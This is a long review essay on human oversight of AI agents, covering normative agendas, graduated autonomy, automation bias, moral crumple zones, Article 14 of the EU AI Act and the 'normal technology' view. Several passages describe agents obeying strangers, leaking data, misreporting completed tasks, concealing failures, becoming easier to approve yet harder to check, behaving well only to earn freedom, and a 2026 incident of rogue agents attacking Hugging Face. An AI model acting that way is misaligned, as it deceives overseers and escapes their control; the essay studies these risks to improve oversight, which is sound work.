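Veluwenkamp also saw a problem with using tracking to assign responsibility. If morality consists in making the world better, as utilitarians think, then the driver, the designer and everyone else have the same reason to prevent an accident. Knowing that a car tracks that reason doesn't help us work out which of them is responsible. He would therefore assign responsibility by the tracing condition alone.

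Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that many reasons come with a role. A professor has to look after her own students because she is their supervisor, and keep her institution's secrets because she belongs to it. A system that tracks the reasons that come with her role is therefore tracking her reasons. The reply seems right, but it limits the theory to cases where someone has an identifiable role.

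*Meaningful Human Control: Actionable Properties for AI System Development* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2023) turns the philosophy into four properties that engineers can design for. First, the people and the system need an explicit boundary around the morally charged situations in which the system may act. The manager's agent might handle delivery dates, for example, but not a supplier's bereavement. Second, the people and the system need compatible pictures of the task, so that the manager and the agent use "urgent" in the same way. Third, a person's responsibility has to match her ability and authority to control the system, which rules out blaming an assistant who can't change the settings. Fourth, the system's actions need explicit links to people who know that they are morally responsible, so that every email can be traced to somebody who expects to answer for it.

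### Oversight before the act

Baum and colleagues use this thinking to work out what anticipatory oversight of an AI agent requires. In their example, the leader of a research group has a secretary agent that sorts her messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved each one, she might as well do without the agent, but if she looked only at general patterns, she might not notice a harm until it had been building for weeks.

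Baum and colleagues draw on Thomas Sheridan's work on supervising automated machinery, which divides the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The more a machine does by itself, the harder it is to monitor, so they move most of the effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

Good managers already treat their staff this way. But a new employee learns a lot from colleagues, and a manager can ask him whether he understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think nobody can rely on either with an agent, so the research leader has to write down much that she would normally leave unsaid.

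She writes it in what they call a *normative agenda*, which has four kinds of content:

- *Purposes*: protect her research time and keep her correspondents informed.
- *Authorisation boundaries*: decline meetings if necessary, but never send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- *Considerations*: students' supervision matters more than press interviews.
- *Escalation triggers*: stop and ask if a message threatens legal action, if the case is unlike earlier ones, or if recent decisions show a worrying pattern.

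These entries work as defaults with exceptions. The agent may normally decline an unsolicited request from a journalist, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator. No list could cover every such case. Baum and colleagues instead want the agenda to preserve the reasons behind each entry, so that the agent can weigh them when the entries conflict.

An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Training can make the agent respond to it, and engineers can restrict the agent's decision process so that certain actions are unavailable whatever it is inclined to do. They can also limit the agent from outside, for instance by confining it to an isolated environment or using a separate monitor that returns control to a human.

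Then she inspects the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 people ask to meet her in a week, 20 of them students. The agent declines 14 of the students (70 per cent) and 8 of the other 40 people (20 per cent), although every refusal has a sensible explanation, usually that the student asked late and the slot was taken. Saying that students come first was not enough, because she had never reserved any time for them. She adds two hours a day for supervision and checks again the following week.

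Baum and colleagues call this cycle of specification, running and inspection a spiral because each turn should improve the agenda. The cycle works only if she can read the agent's records (a million machine-readable justifications would be useless to her) and if her changes take effect before the next inspection.

The triggers are probably the weakest part, because they have to pick out the cases that need her. Suppose the agent handles 300 items a day and 3 of them need her attention. If the triggers catch 90 per cent of those and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest, she gets about 18 interruptions a day, of which fewer than 3 matter, and she still misses 3 important items every ten days. More sensitive triggers would miss fewer items but interrupt her more often, until she was back to approving messages all day.

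Baum and colleagues identify four places where the arrangement can fail. In a *specification failure*, the research leader never mentions confidentiality, and the agent forwards a manuscript. In a *translation failure*, she mentions it, but the software reduces her reasons to a list of forbidden words. In a *compliance failure*, the agent has a rule it can use but forwards the manuscript anyway, perhaps because a stranger's message persuaded it to. In an *inspection failure*, nobody checks the records against the agenda, and the agent keeps forwarding manuscripts. The research leader is responsible for a bad agenda and for careless inspection, while the company that provides the agent is responsible for translation, compliance, and any records that nobody could have read.

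Compliance failures already occur. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which researchers attacked working agents to find their weaknesses. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information, and reported tasks as complete when they were not. Baum and colleagues, who offer the most developed plan for designing control into agents, conclude that current systems don't seem to meet the plan's requirements in any substantial sense, and that people should postpone high-risk uses of agents until they do.

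### Autonomy earned by performance

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), takes a more practical approach. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of the leading AI companies. Its companion report on agents states that humans can't approve every action, and recommends requiring human decisions based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It cites a framework from Singapore's government that requires approval for high-stakes or irreversible decisions, for unusual behaviour, and wherever the user has set a limit. For other actions, people can watch the agent, review its work in batches, or use other AI systems to help.

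The report recommends graduated autonomy, in which people relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This complements the research leader's agenda, which she revises mainly because she learns what she values through inspection. Graduated autonomy depends instead on what people learn about the agent.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also say that the controls for stopping an agent should sit outside its reasoning process, where it can't tamper with them. People should be able to slow the agent down, isolate it or shut it off, depending on how serious the problem is. They should also be able to undo what it did, though some actions can't be undone, such as sending a manuscript to someone who has already read it.

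How much good behaviour should earn how much autonomy? Suppose an agent has made *n* independent decisions without a serious error. The highest error rate *p* that is still compatible with this record, at 95 per cent confidence, solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so that *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 error-free decisions, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as one in 100. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free decisions, or about a month of continuous work at 40 an hour. That is feasible for routine mail, but if a legal threat arrives once a month, even 300 examples would take 25 years to collect. The research leader can learn little about how the agent handles legal threats from its good record with meeting requests, so she should relax approvals separately for each kind of decision, and perhaps never for the rare and serious ones.

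The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe self-improving agents as a moving target that needs its own methods of risk assessment, and list them among the gaps in current practice. If an agent rewrites its tools in March, its record from February is weaker evidence about what it will do in April. Their companion report also leaves out agents that work as engineered and effectively pursue misaligned goals. Such an agent might behave perfectly as long as doing so earned it more freedom.

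### Objections

A common complaint is that nobody can measure meaningful human control. Calvert thinks the concept still gives engineers too little explicit guidance, and that attempts to apply it have diverged. He and his colleagues have tried to score the tracing condition for automated cars. They list the driver, the vehicle and the traffic environment as components, and estimate how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Such a score could help compare two designs, although it depends on which people and abilities the engineers count.

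Tracking may be easier to test than the complaint suggests, because testers can often try out a counterfactual. They can send the secretary agent 1,000 pairs of requests, identical except that one comes from a student and the other from a journalist. If the agenda puts students first and the agent treats both the same, it isn't tracking that reason. An agent that recognises tests could make the results unreliable, and distal reasons are harder to vary one at a time. Tests also can't establish which reasons ought to matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they hold different norms.

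An agenda may also give only an illusion of control. A company can write a good agenda, schedule regular inspections and file the reports without changing anything the agent does. It may even satisfy a regulator, because the paperwork looks like the effective human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

Baum and colleagues admit that their requirements make the illusion easier to identify but don't prevent it. Somebody still has to check for it. One sign would be an agenda that hasn't changed after a year of inspections, because by then the agent has probably met at least one case that its owner didn't foresee.

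The objection about fairness is harder to answer. Suppose the research leader writes a careful agenda and inspects the agent's work every week, but a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for the leak, a requirement they call *strict moral answerability*. This seems likely to create what other researchers call a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a machine's failure.

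Their defence separates having to answer for something from being blamed for it. The research leader owes the people affected an account of what she did and why. She may justify herself by showing that nothing was wrong with the agenda, or admit a gap in it and offer an excuse, such as that she could not reasonably have known about it. She deserves blame only if she can do neither.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that she doesn't even owe an answer, because she had no opportunity to respond to a danger she couldn't foresee. Baum and colleagues use Maximilian Kiener's reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. She didn't need to foresee this particular leak to know that an agent with access to manuscripts might leak one.

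This is persuasive for familiar types of harm, but less so for types nobody had thought of, since nobody can take precautions against those. It also leaves a good deal to luck. Two equally careful people may write equally sensible agendas, and only one agenda may happen to cover the case that arises. Baum and colleagues accept this, and say that a person owes an answer regardless of luck, though luck may affect how good an answer she can give.

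Employers and newspapers may not distinguish answering for something from being to blame for it as carefully as philosophers do. Baum and colleagues also leave open who should compensate the victims, and their account covers only one person who supervises her own agents. They have not yet worked out who must answer if her secretary agent leaks the draft while negotiating with a publisher's agent.

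## The view that a human in the loop is often a formality

When written rules can't cover every case, the usual safeguard is to put a person in the loop. Critics think this person often can't do the job, and some argue that requiring one can make matters worse. Their argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

### What automation leaves to people

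Designers who consider operators slow and unreliable automate as much of the work as possible. They leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate, and also expect them to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that this gives operators the hardest cases and removes the routine work that would have prepared them.

An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new level of output with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a novice again when he has to take over. Conditions are likely to be unusual then, because the machine has just failed, and he starts without a clear idea of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the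 plant's behavior, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that. Automation can therefore make the timing condition harder to meet, because people need longer to understand a failure and stop it.

Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience. Software companies may face the same problem. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times). Today's senior engineers learned by writing code themselves. If their juniors don't, the company may eventually run out of people qualified to approve these changes.

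Watching a machine is hard. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

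Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't repeat the computer's calculations in time, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". That is too strong as a general claim, since checking can be much easier than doing. Anyone can confirm that a key opens a lock without being able to cut one. But her claim holds where the checker would need the same judgement that the machine was supposed to replace.

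### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It takes two forms. A manager may miss a problem because her email agent didn't flag it, or she may follow the agent's advice even though the contract in front of her contradicts it. The Straits Times describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

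One reason is that checking rarely finds a mistake. If the agent makes one serious mistake in 200 emails and a proper check takes three minutes, the manager spends ten hours checking to catch one mistake. Skimming gives the same result as careful reading 199 times out of 200, so she gets almost no sign that her attention has slipped. Seeing the agent's suggestion first also pulls her opinion towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

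Telling people about the bias doesn't eliminate it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's work.

### Blame without control

A person who can't effectively oversee a system may still take the blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the reputation of the technology is protected.

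Her oldest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. The operators inferred it from the level in a different tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started it.

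In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. The plane's angle to the airflow then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

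News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish traces part of the trouble to certification, because regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself is the problem, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be judged to have failed.

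Elish chose famous accidents, and she acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when software errors caused a radiation machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses. The blame fell on the manufacturer, not the technicians. Investigators had spent months looking for the cause by the time the public heard about the overdoses.

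Accidents are also a biased sample of what operators do, because a flight on which the pilot quietly corrects the autopilot doesn't lead to an inquiry. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a related objection, that experts on how people work with machines tend to treat human variability as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. So these cases show that a human in the loop can take the blame for failures she couldn't control, but they don't show how often she prevents failures.

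### How a human check can do harm

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents about government algorithms, and argues that human oversight can make decisions worse. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, but an agency can get around this by adding someone to rubber-stamp the decisions. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Seven require "meaningful" human input, though none defines it precisely.

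He finds that people generally use their discretion badly. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is dangerous, but frequently to detain people despite a recommendation to release them, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards others with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning don't reliably help, and can increase people's trust in wrong answers. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were among the exceptions, and overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

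Some simple arithmetic makes it clearer when a reviewer helps. Let *e* be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she spoils. The error rate after her review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*,

which is lower than *e* only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. Take a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of errors and spoils 5 per cent of correct decisions. If the machine is wrong 20 per cent of the time, she cuts the error rate to 12 per cent. If it is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, she raises the rate to almost 7 per cent. So a better machine needs a better reviewer, whereas Bainbridge's argument suggests that it will tend to get a worse one.

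This counts all errors equally, which suits a judge's decisions better than an agent's actions. A judge who wrongly detains someone does serious harm, while a reviewer who wrongly stops an agent from deleting a folder usually causes a delay of a few minutes. Even a reviewer of agents who often makes mistakes may therefore do more good than harm.

But Green's second argument applies even to a reviewer who never makes a decision worse. Suppose an agency would reject a tool that is wrong 10 per cent of the time if nobody checked its decisions, but adopts it in the belief that staff will catch nine errors in ten, leaving 1 per cent of decisions wrong. In fact they catch two in ten, so 8 per cent are wrong. The staff have improved the tool's decisions slightly, but the agency is using a tool it should have rejected because it expected them to catch more errors. I think this is the strongest form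 of the claim that requiring a human can make matters worse.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have given him the same one without the program. Green objects that a program can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that can't change any is useless.

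In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators rather than the software, though by his own account the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. These cases show officials using human oversight to defend doubtful tools, but they don't quite prove that the officials would have abandoned the tools without that oversight.

### Supervising an agent

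Most of this evidence concerns systems that make one prediction at a time. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents are considerably harder to oversee.

A judge with a risk score has one number to compare with a case file. Suppose instead that the manager asks her agent to arrange a trip to a trade fair. The agent searches for hotels, books one, moves three meetings and writes to the people affected. When it asks permission to cancel a flight, she needs to know what it has already done, why it wants to cancel, and what it will do next. The records she would have to read are long, arrive quickly, and may be spread over several programs that pass information to one another. They may also be wrong, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.

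The manager is both the agent's user and its overseer. She wants the trip booked, and every question she asks delays it. After many harmless requests, she may develop approval fatigue and stop looking closely at what she approves.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who supervise agents. They say the work wears down the abilities it depends on, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research in which some experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

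The paper reports no experiment of its own. Decades of research on automation support its claims that attention lapses during routine monitoring and that unused skills fade, but the evidence for a lasting decline in people who supervise AI agents is much thinner. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they were not supervising an agent. Lower connectivity during the task may also mean only that they were doing less of the work. Some of the other evidence comes from personal accounts, including an anonymous Reddit post. A better test would measure how well reviewers spot errors unaided before and after six months of supervising agents, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand.

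### Careless approvals as lessons

The paper's most original argument is that a tired reviewer may teach an agent to produce work that is easy to approve, if approvals count as successes. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and companies often judge deployed agents partly by how often users disapprove of what they do.

Suppose an alert reviewer approves 95 per cent of sound plans and 25 per cent of flawed ones. Training an agent on her approvals strongly favours sound plans. Now suppose she is tired and approves 90 per cent of sound plans and 84 per cent of flawed ones, and that a confident, easily skimmed summary adds nine points to either figure. She then approves 93 per cent of flawed plans that have such a summary and 90 per cent of sound plans that don't. Training on these approvals rewards the summary more than soundness, so the next version of the agent will be easier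 to approve and harder to check, even though nobody intended this.

These numbers are invented, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They have evidence for some of its parts. Users prefer chatbots that agree with them, and in a study of real conversations with Claude, users favourably rated exchanges that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Other experiments found agents concealing failures. But the paper gives no example of an agent that became harder to oversee because its developer trained it on careless approvals.

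Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. They take this as a further reason not to rely on human feedback to correct the models. But it weakens the feedback loop they describe, because tired people's approvals matter less if developers don't train on them.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act goes well beyond requiring somebody to be present. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. The company that provides such a system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to

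- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* guide, oversight measures should also be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

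This answers part of the criticism, because the law requires overseers to have certain abilities, not just to sign off. The weakest requirement is that overseers remain aware of automation bias, since the research Green cites suggests that awareness isn't enough to overcome it. It is also unclear how an inspector would check any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

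The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each would wrongly confirm 60 per cent of false matches, and they judge independently, both will confirm only 36 per cent. But if the same misleading photograph and computer score persuade them both, the figure could be close to 60 per cent. The Act allows exemptions for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom, if EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

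The Act fits agents less well. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the EU drafted it before agents were widely used, and that agents aren't necessarily high-risk systems. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving employees discounts when they asked. A small shop would hardly count as high-risk, and neither would the manager's email agent. If a university used the same agent to select applicants, Article 14 would apply.

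Even then, the overseer might struggle to use the powers the Act gives her. She can override a recommendation before anyone acts on it, but an agent may have already acted by the time she looks at its output. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Regulators could use the delay to work out what evidence would show that oversight is effective.

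### Making the check real

Critics of human oversight generally want to keep the human, and one of their better-supported remedies is to have reviewers make their own judgment first. For example, a judge would write down her view of a defendant before seeing the risk score, which prevents anchoring and leaves a record of when the score changed her mind. Green cites experiments in which prompting people in this way improved the decisions they made with an algorithm. The remedy suits AI agents less well, because a manager who has to plan a whole trip before seeing the agent's plan saves little time. There is also some evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

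An organisation can also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. If she catches 8 out of 20, her true rate is probably between 20 and 60 per cent, which is imprecise but far better than assuming she catches everything. Bainbridge warned against the related idea of making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors should do less damage to trust if reviewers know that errors are being planted and somebody removes the ones they miss.

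Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by running the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or at least by practising on a simulator. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand sometimes for the same reason. A software company could have its reviewers write some code without AI every week. Such practice is expensive, and Bainbridge noted that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. Rotating reviewers between tasks and giving them breaks is simpler, and fits her report that people can't effectively monitor a system for more than about half an hour when little happens.

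Mitchell and colleagues also recommend separating the person who checks an agent's work from the person who benefits when it goes ahead. A bank can do this with payments, but an office manager can't easily do it with her own email. They warn that recording how quickly reviewers work and how often they object is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers reward objections, reviewers will probably object to sound plans too.

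Green would put the burden on government agencies, which would have to assume that human oversight doesn't work until they had evidence that it does. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would test whether its staff make better decisions with it and can catch its errors. The agency would then publish its case, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. Some algorithms would fail before that stage, because Green thinks no amount of oversight can justify a tool that violates people's rights.

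This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, and it would have exposed the agency whose staff caught two errors in ten. It would be harder to apply to AI agents. A careful trial might take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The agency would then have to repeat at least part of the trial or keep using the old version.

### Three replies

One reply is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Aviation gives some support to both sides, since pilots did learn to work with automation, but they had decades, compulsory training and careful investigations of every major crash.

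Another reply is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they note that explanations can be wrong and that no interface prevents fatigue after hours of approvals. The most useful tools are probably those that give the reviewer less to check. If a program automatically blocks any email containing bank details, she doesn't have to look for them, whereas a longer explanation gives her more to read.

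The last reply is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems to reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require, and that different users want conflicting things. The reply still has some force, because a routine reviewer does more harm than good once the machine's error rate is low enough. But approvals from people who have stopped reading don't show what the error rate is, so a company that wanted to drop the human check for this reason would need other evidence of the agent's reliability.

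## The view that ordinary engineering and institutions are enough

Some writers think AI mostly needs more of the kinds of safeguards that people already use for other dangerous technologies. These safeguards rarely involve approving each thing the technology does. Nobody authorises every journey a lift makes, but lifts have brakes that grip the rails if the cable snaps, inspectors who test the brakes, and owners whom a court can order to pay damages.

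Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects will take decades to spread. They don't consider it minor, and compare it with electricity. They exclude military AI and present their view as the most likely middle course, not a certainty.

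### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor think comparisons like Russell's, between people and gorillas, should focus on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from ancestors who couldn't have altered the climate if they had tried, but have more power because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they would compare AI with people who have AI's help.

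Proponents of this view think people could lose control of AI in two steps. Growing capability first gives a system power, and that power then escapes human control. Research on aligning AI systems with what people want concentrates on the second step. Proponents of this view expect capability to keep growing, but they would rather block the first step by limiting what a capable system can access. For example, a manager's email agent may be brilliant at finance, but it has no power over her company's money without access to the bank account.

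Restricting an agent's access works as long as the agent can't use its capabilities to get around the restriction. An agent that is good at breaking into computers may be able to get into an account it was denied, so hacking is a difficult case for the distinction between capability and access.

They also answer Wiener's worry about speed by arguing that most work doesn't need superhuman reactions. For work that does, such as running a nuclear reactor, they say engineers build narrow automatic devices for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole system.

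### Autonomy follows reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a method, building a product with it, and getting people to use the product. Factory owners had electricity for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because they first had to redesign their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

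Those figures are now more than two years old, and the models have improved a great deal. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag behind even excellent models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn that readers who came to agree with them after the release of GPT-5 may have misunderstood their argument, which was never that models would disappoint. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the change to take decades.

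Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies could expand each trial only as far as the safety of the last one allowed.

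Narayanan and Kapoor think that testing machines on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones protects people from machines that take instructions too literally. They expect that if a robot were told to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" and stole them, it would be taken back for repair long before anyone let it run a factory.

This view is weakest against a machine that behaves well until it controls a factory. Its proponents accept that leading models already show some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals and that better AI also makes better lie detectors. This is a reasonable research plan, but until it succeeds, a machine's record of good behavior isn't reliable evidence that it will keep behaving well.

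A second gap is that slow adoption does not protect the public from systems that can cause harm before anyone adopts them. A developer has to run a new model to find out whether it is reliable, and the attack on Hugging Face happened at that stage.

### Between approving everything and trusting the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of the criticism of keeping a human in the loop. If a person has to approve every action, they expect her either to approve actions without scrutiny or to lose out to a competitor who skips the approvals. But they see approving every action and trusting the model's own judgement as two extremes, and think most useful methods of control lie between them.

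Many of these methods are old. Under the principle of least privilege, the manager gives her email agent access to suppliers' messages but not to the payroll. A fail-safe leaves every draft unsent if the agent crashes. A circuit breaker stops the agent after, say, 50 emails in a minute. She can make its actions reversible by delaying each message. She can also have an auditor sample its work and use a simpler, more dependable program to check the amounts it promises. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of this kind of control, as much factory work already does.

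None of these safeguards has to be perfect if there are several. Suppose three of them each stop 90 per cent of harmful actions and fail independently. Then one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if a shared weakness, such as one password that opens everything, disables all three in one case out of 20, about 51 in 1,000 get through. Even with full independence, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 harmful attempts succeeds (1 − 0.999^1000). Engineers have to be careful when they apply safety figures from lifts to autonomous systems, because an autonomous system may search for gaps in its safeguards and a lift doesn't.

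### Resilience instead of prevention

Since nobody can list AI's risks in advance, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep working. Part of that work is done before a shock occurs. For example, a criminal who uses AI to write a fraudulent email still has to get it past a spam filter, a browser's warning and a trained employee. Fraud is hard to distinguish from marketing when the model is writing the email, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defence at the receiving end.

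They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that knowledge of how to build such AI is already widespread, and that if everyone depends on a few models, one flaw endangers everyone, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The legal review Jotwell notes that this isn't an argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

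The Hugging Face attack gave supporters of this view a good example of how a restriction meant to hinder attackers can hinder the victim. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company couldn't use the leading American models to defend itself, because the Trump administration had made limits on their cybersecurity abilities a condition of release. It used Chinese models instead.

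Some resilience policies, such as protecting whistleblowers or hiring more technical experts into government, would help however AI develops. Others, such as encouraging companies to publish their models for anyone to run, would make a much more powerful AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change policy. But nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, so a change in policy would affect only later models.

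Resilience also depends on people being able to recover from the first bad shock. They can recover from fraud, but they may not be able to recover from catastrophic misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor call that risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't help a government decide how to act before the results are in.

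### Their answer to 2026

After the incidents, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity.

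Security specialists mostly blamed the attack on OpenAI's carelessness, while many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor take a position between these two views. They say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but that more capable agents will need better ones. They would make companies liable for what their agents do, and would put additional money into control rather than alignment.

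They also say the attack partly vindicates them. They had predicted continuity, meaning that dangerous behaviour would appear while it was still fairly harmless, and the agents were caught early and were bad at covering their tracks. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* makes a similar argument, comparing the attack with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that infected a tenth of the internet's machines in 1988 and prompted institutions to prepare for worse. It argues that people should even welcome such incidents.

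The evidence for continuity is weaker than it looks, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not be in the record. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, reads the same incident the other way. He thinks it followed nearly the course an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. Both readings fit the facts, but they differ over whether the next warning will also be small, and one incident can't settle that.

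### Machines without purposes

In a post for the Internet Governance Project, Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, makes a more philosophical argument that a machine can't take control from people because it has no purposes to pursue. He argues that people decide what AI does and what counts as success for it, and that only living things have values. In his view, a machine could work against its program only if it became alive, able to preserve and reproduce itself without human help. He thinks a government worried about a rival life form should inspect biotechnology laboratories.

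He distinguishes three orders of control. A person who eats when hungry exercises the first, as does a missile that homes in on the target its user chose. The second arises among many actors who depend on one another, as in a market, which nobody directs. The third is public policy, through which people intervene in the other two when they dislike the results.

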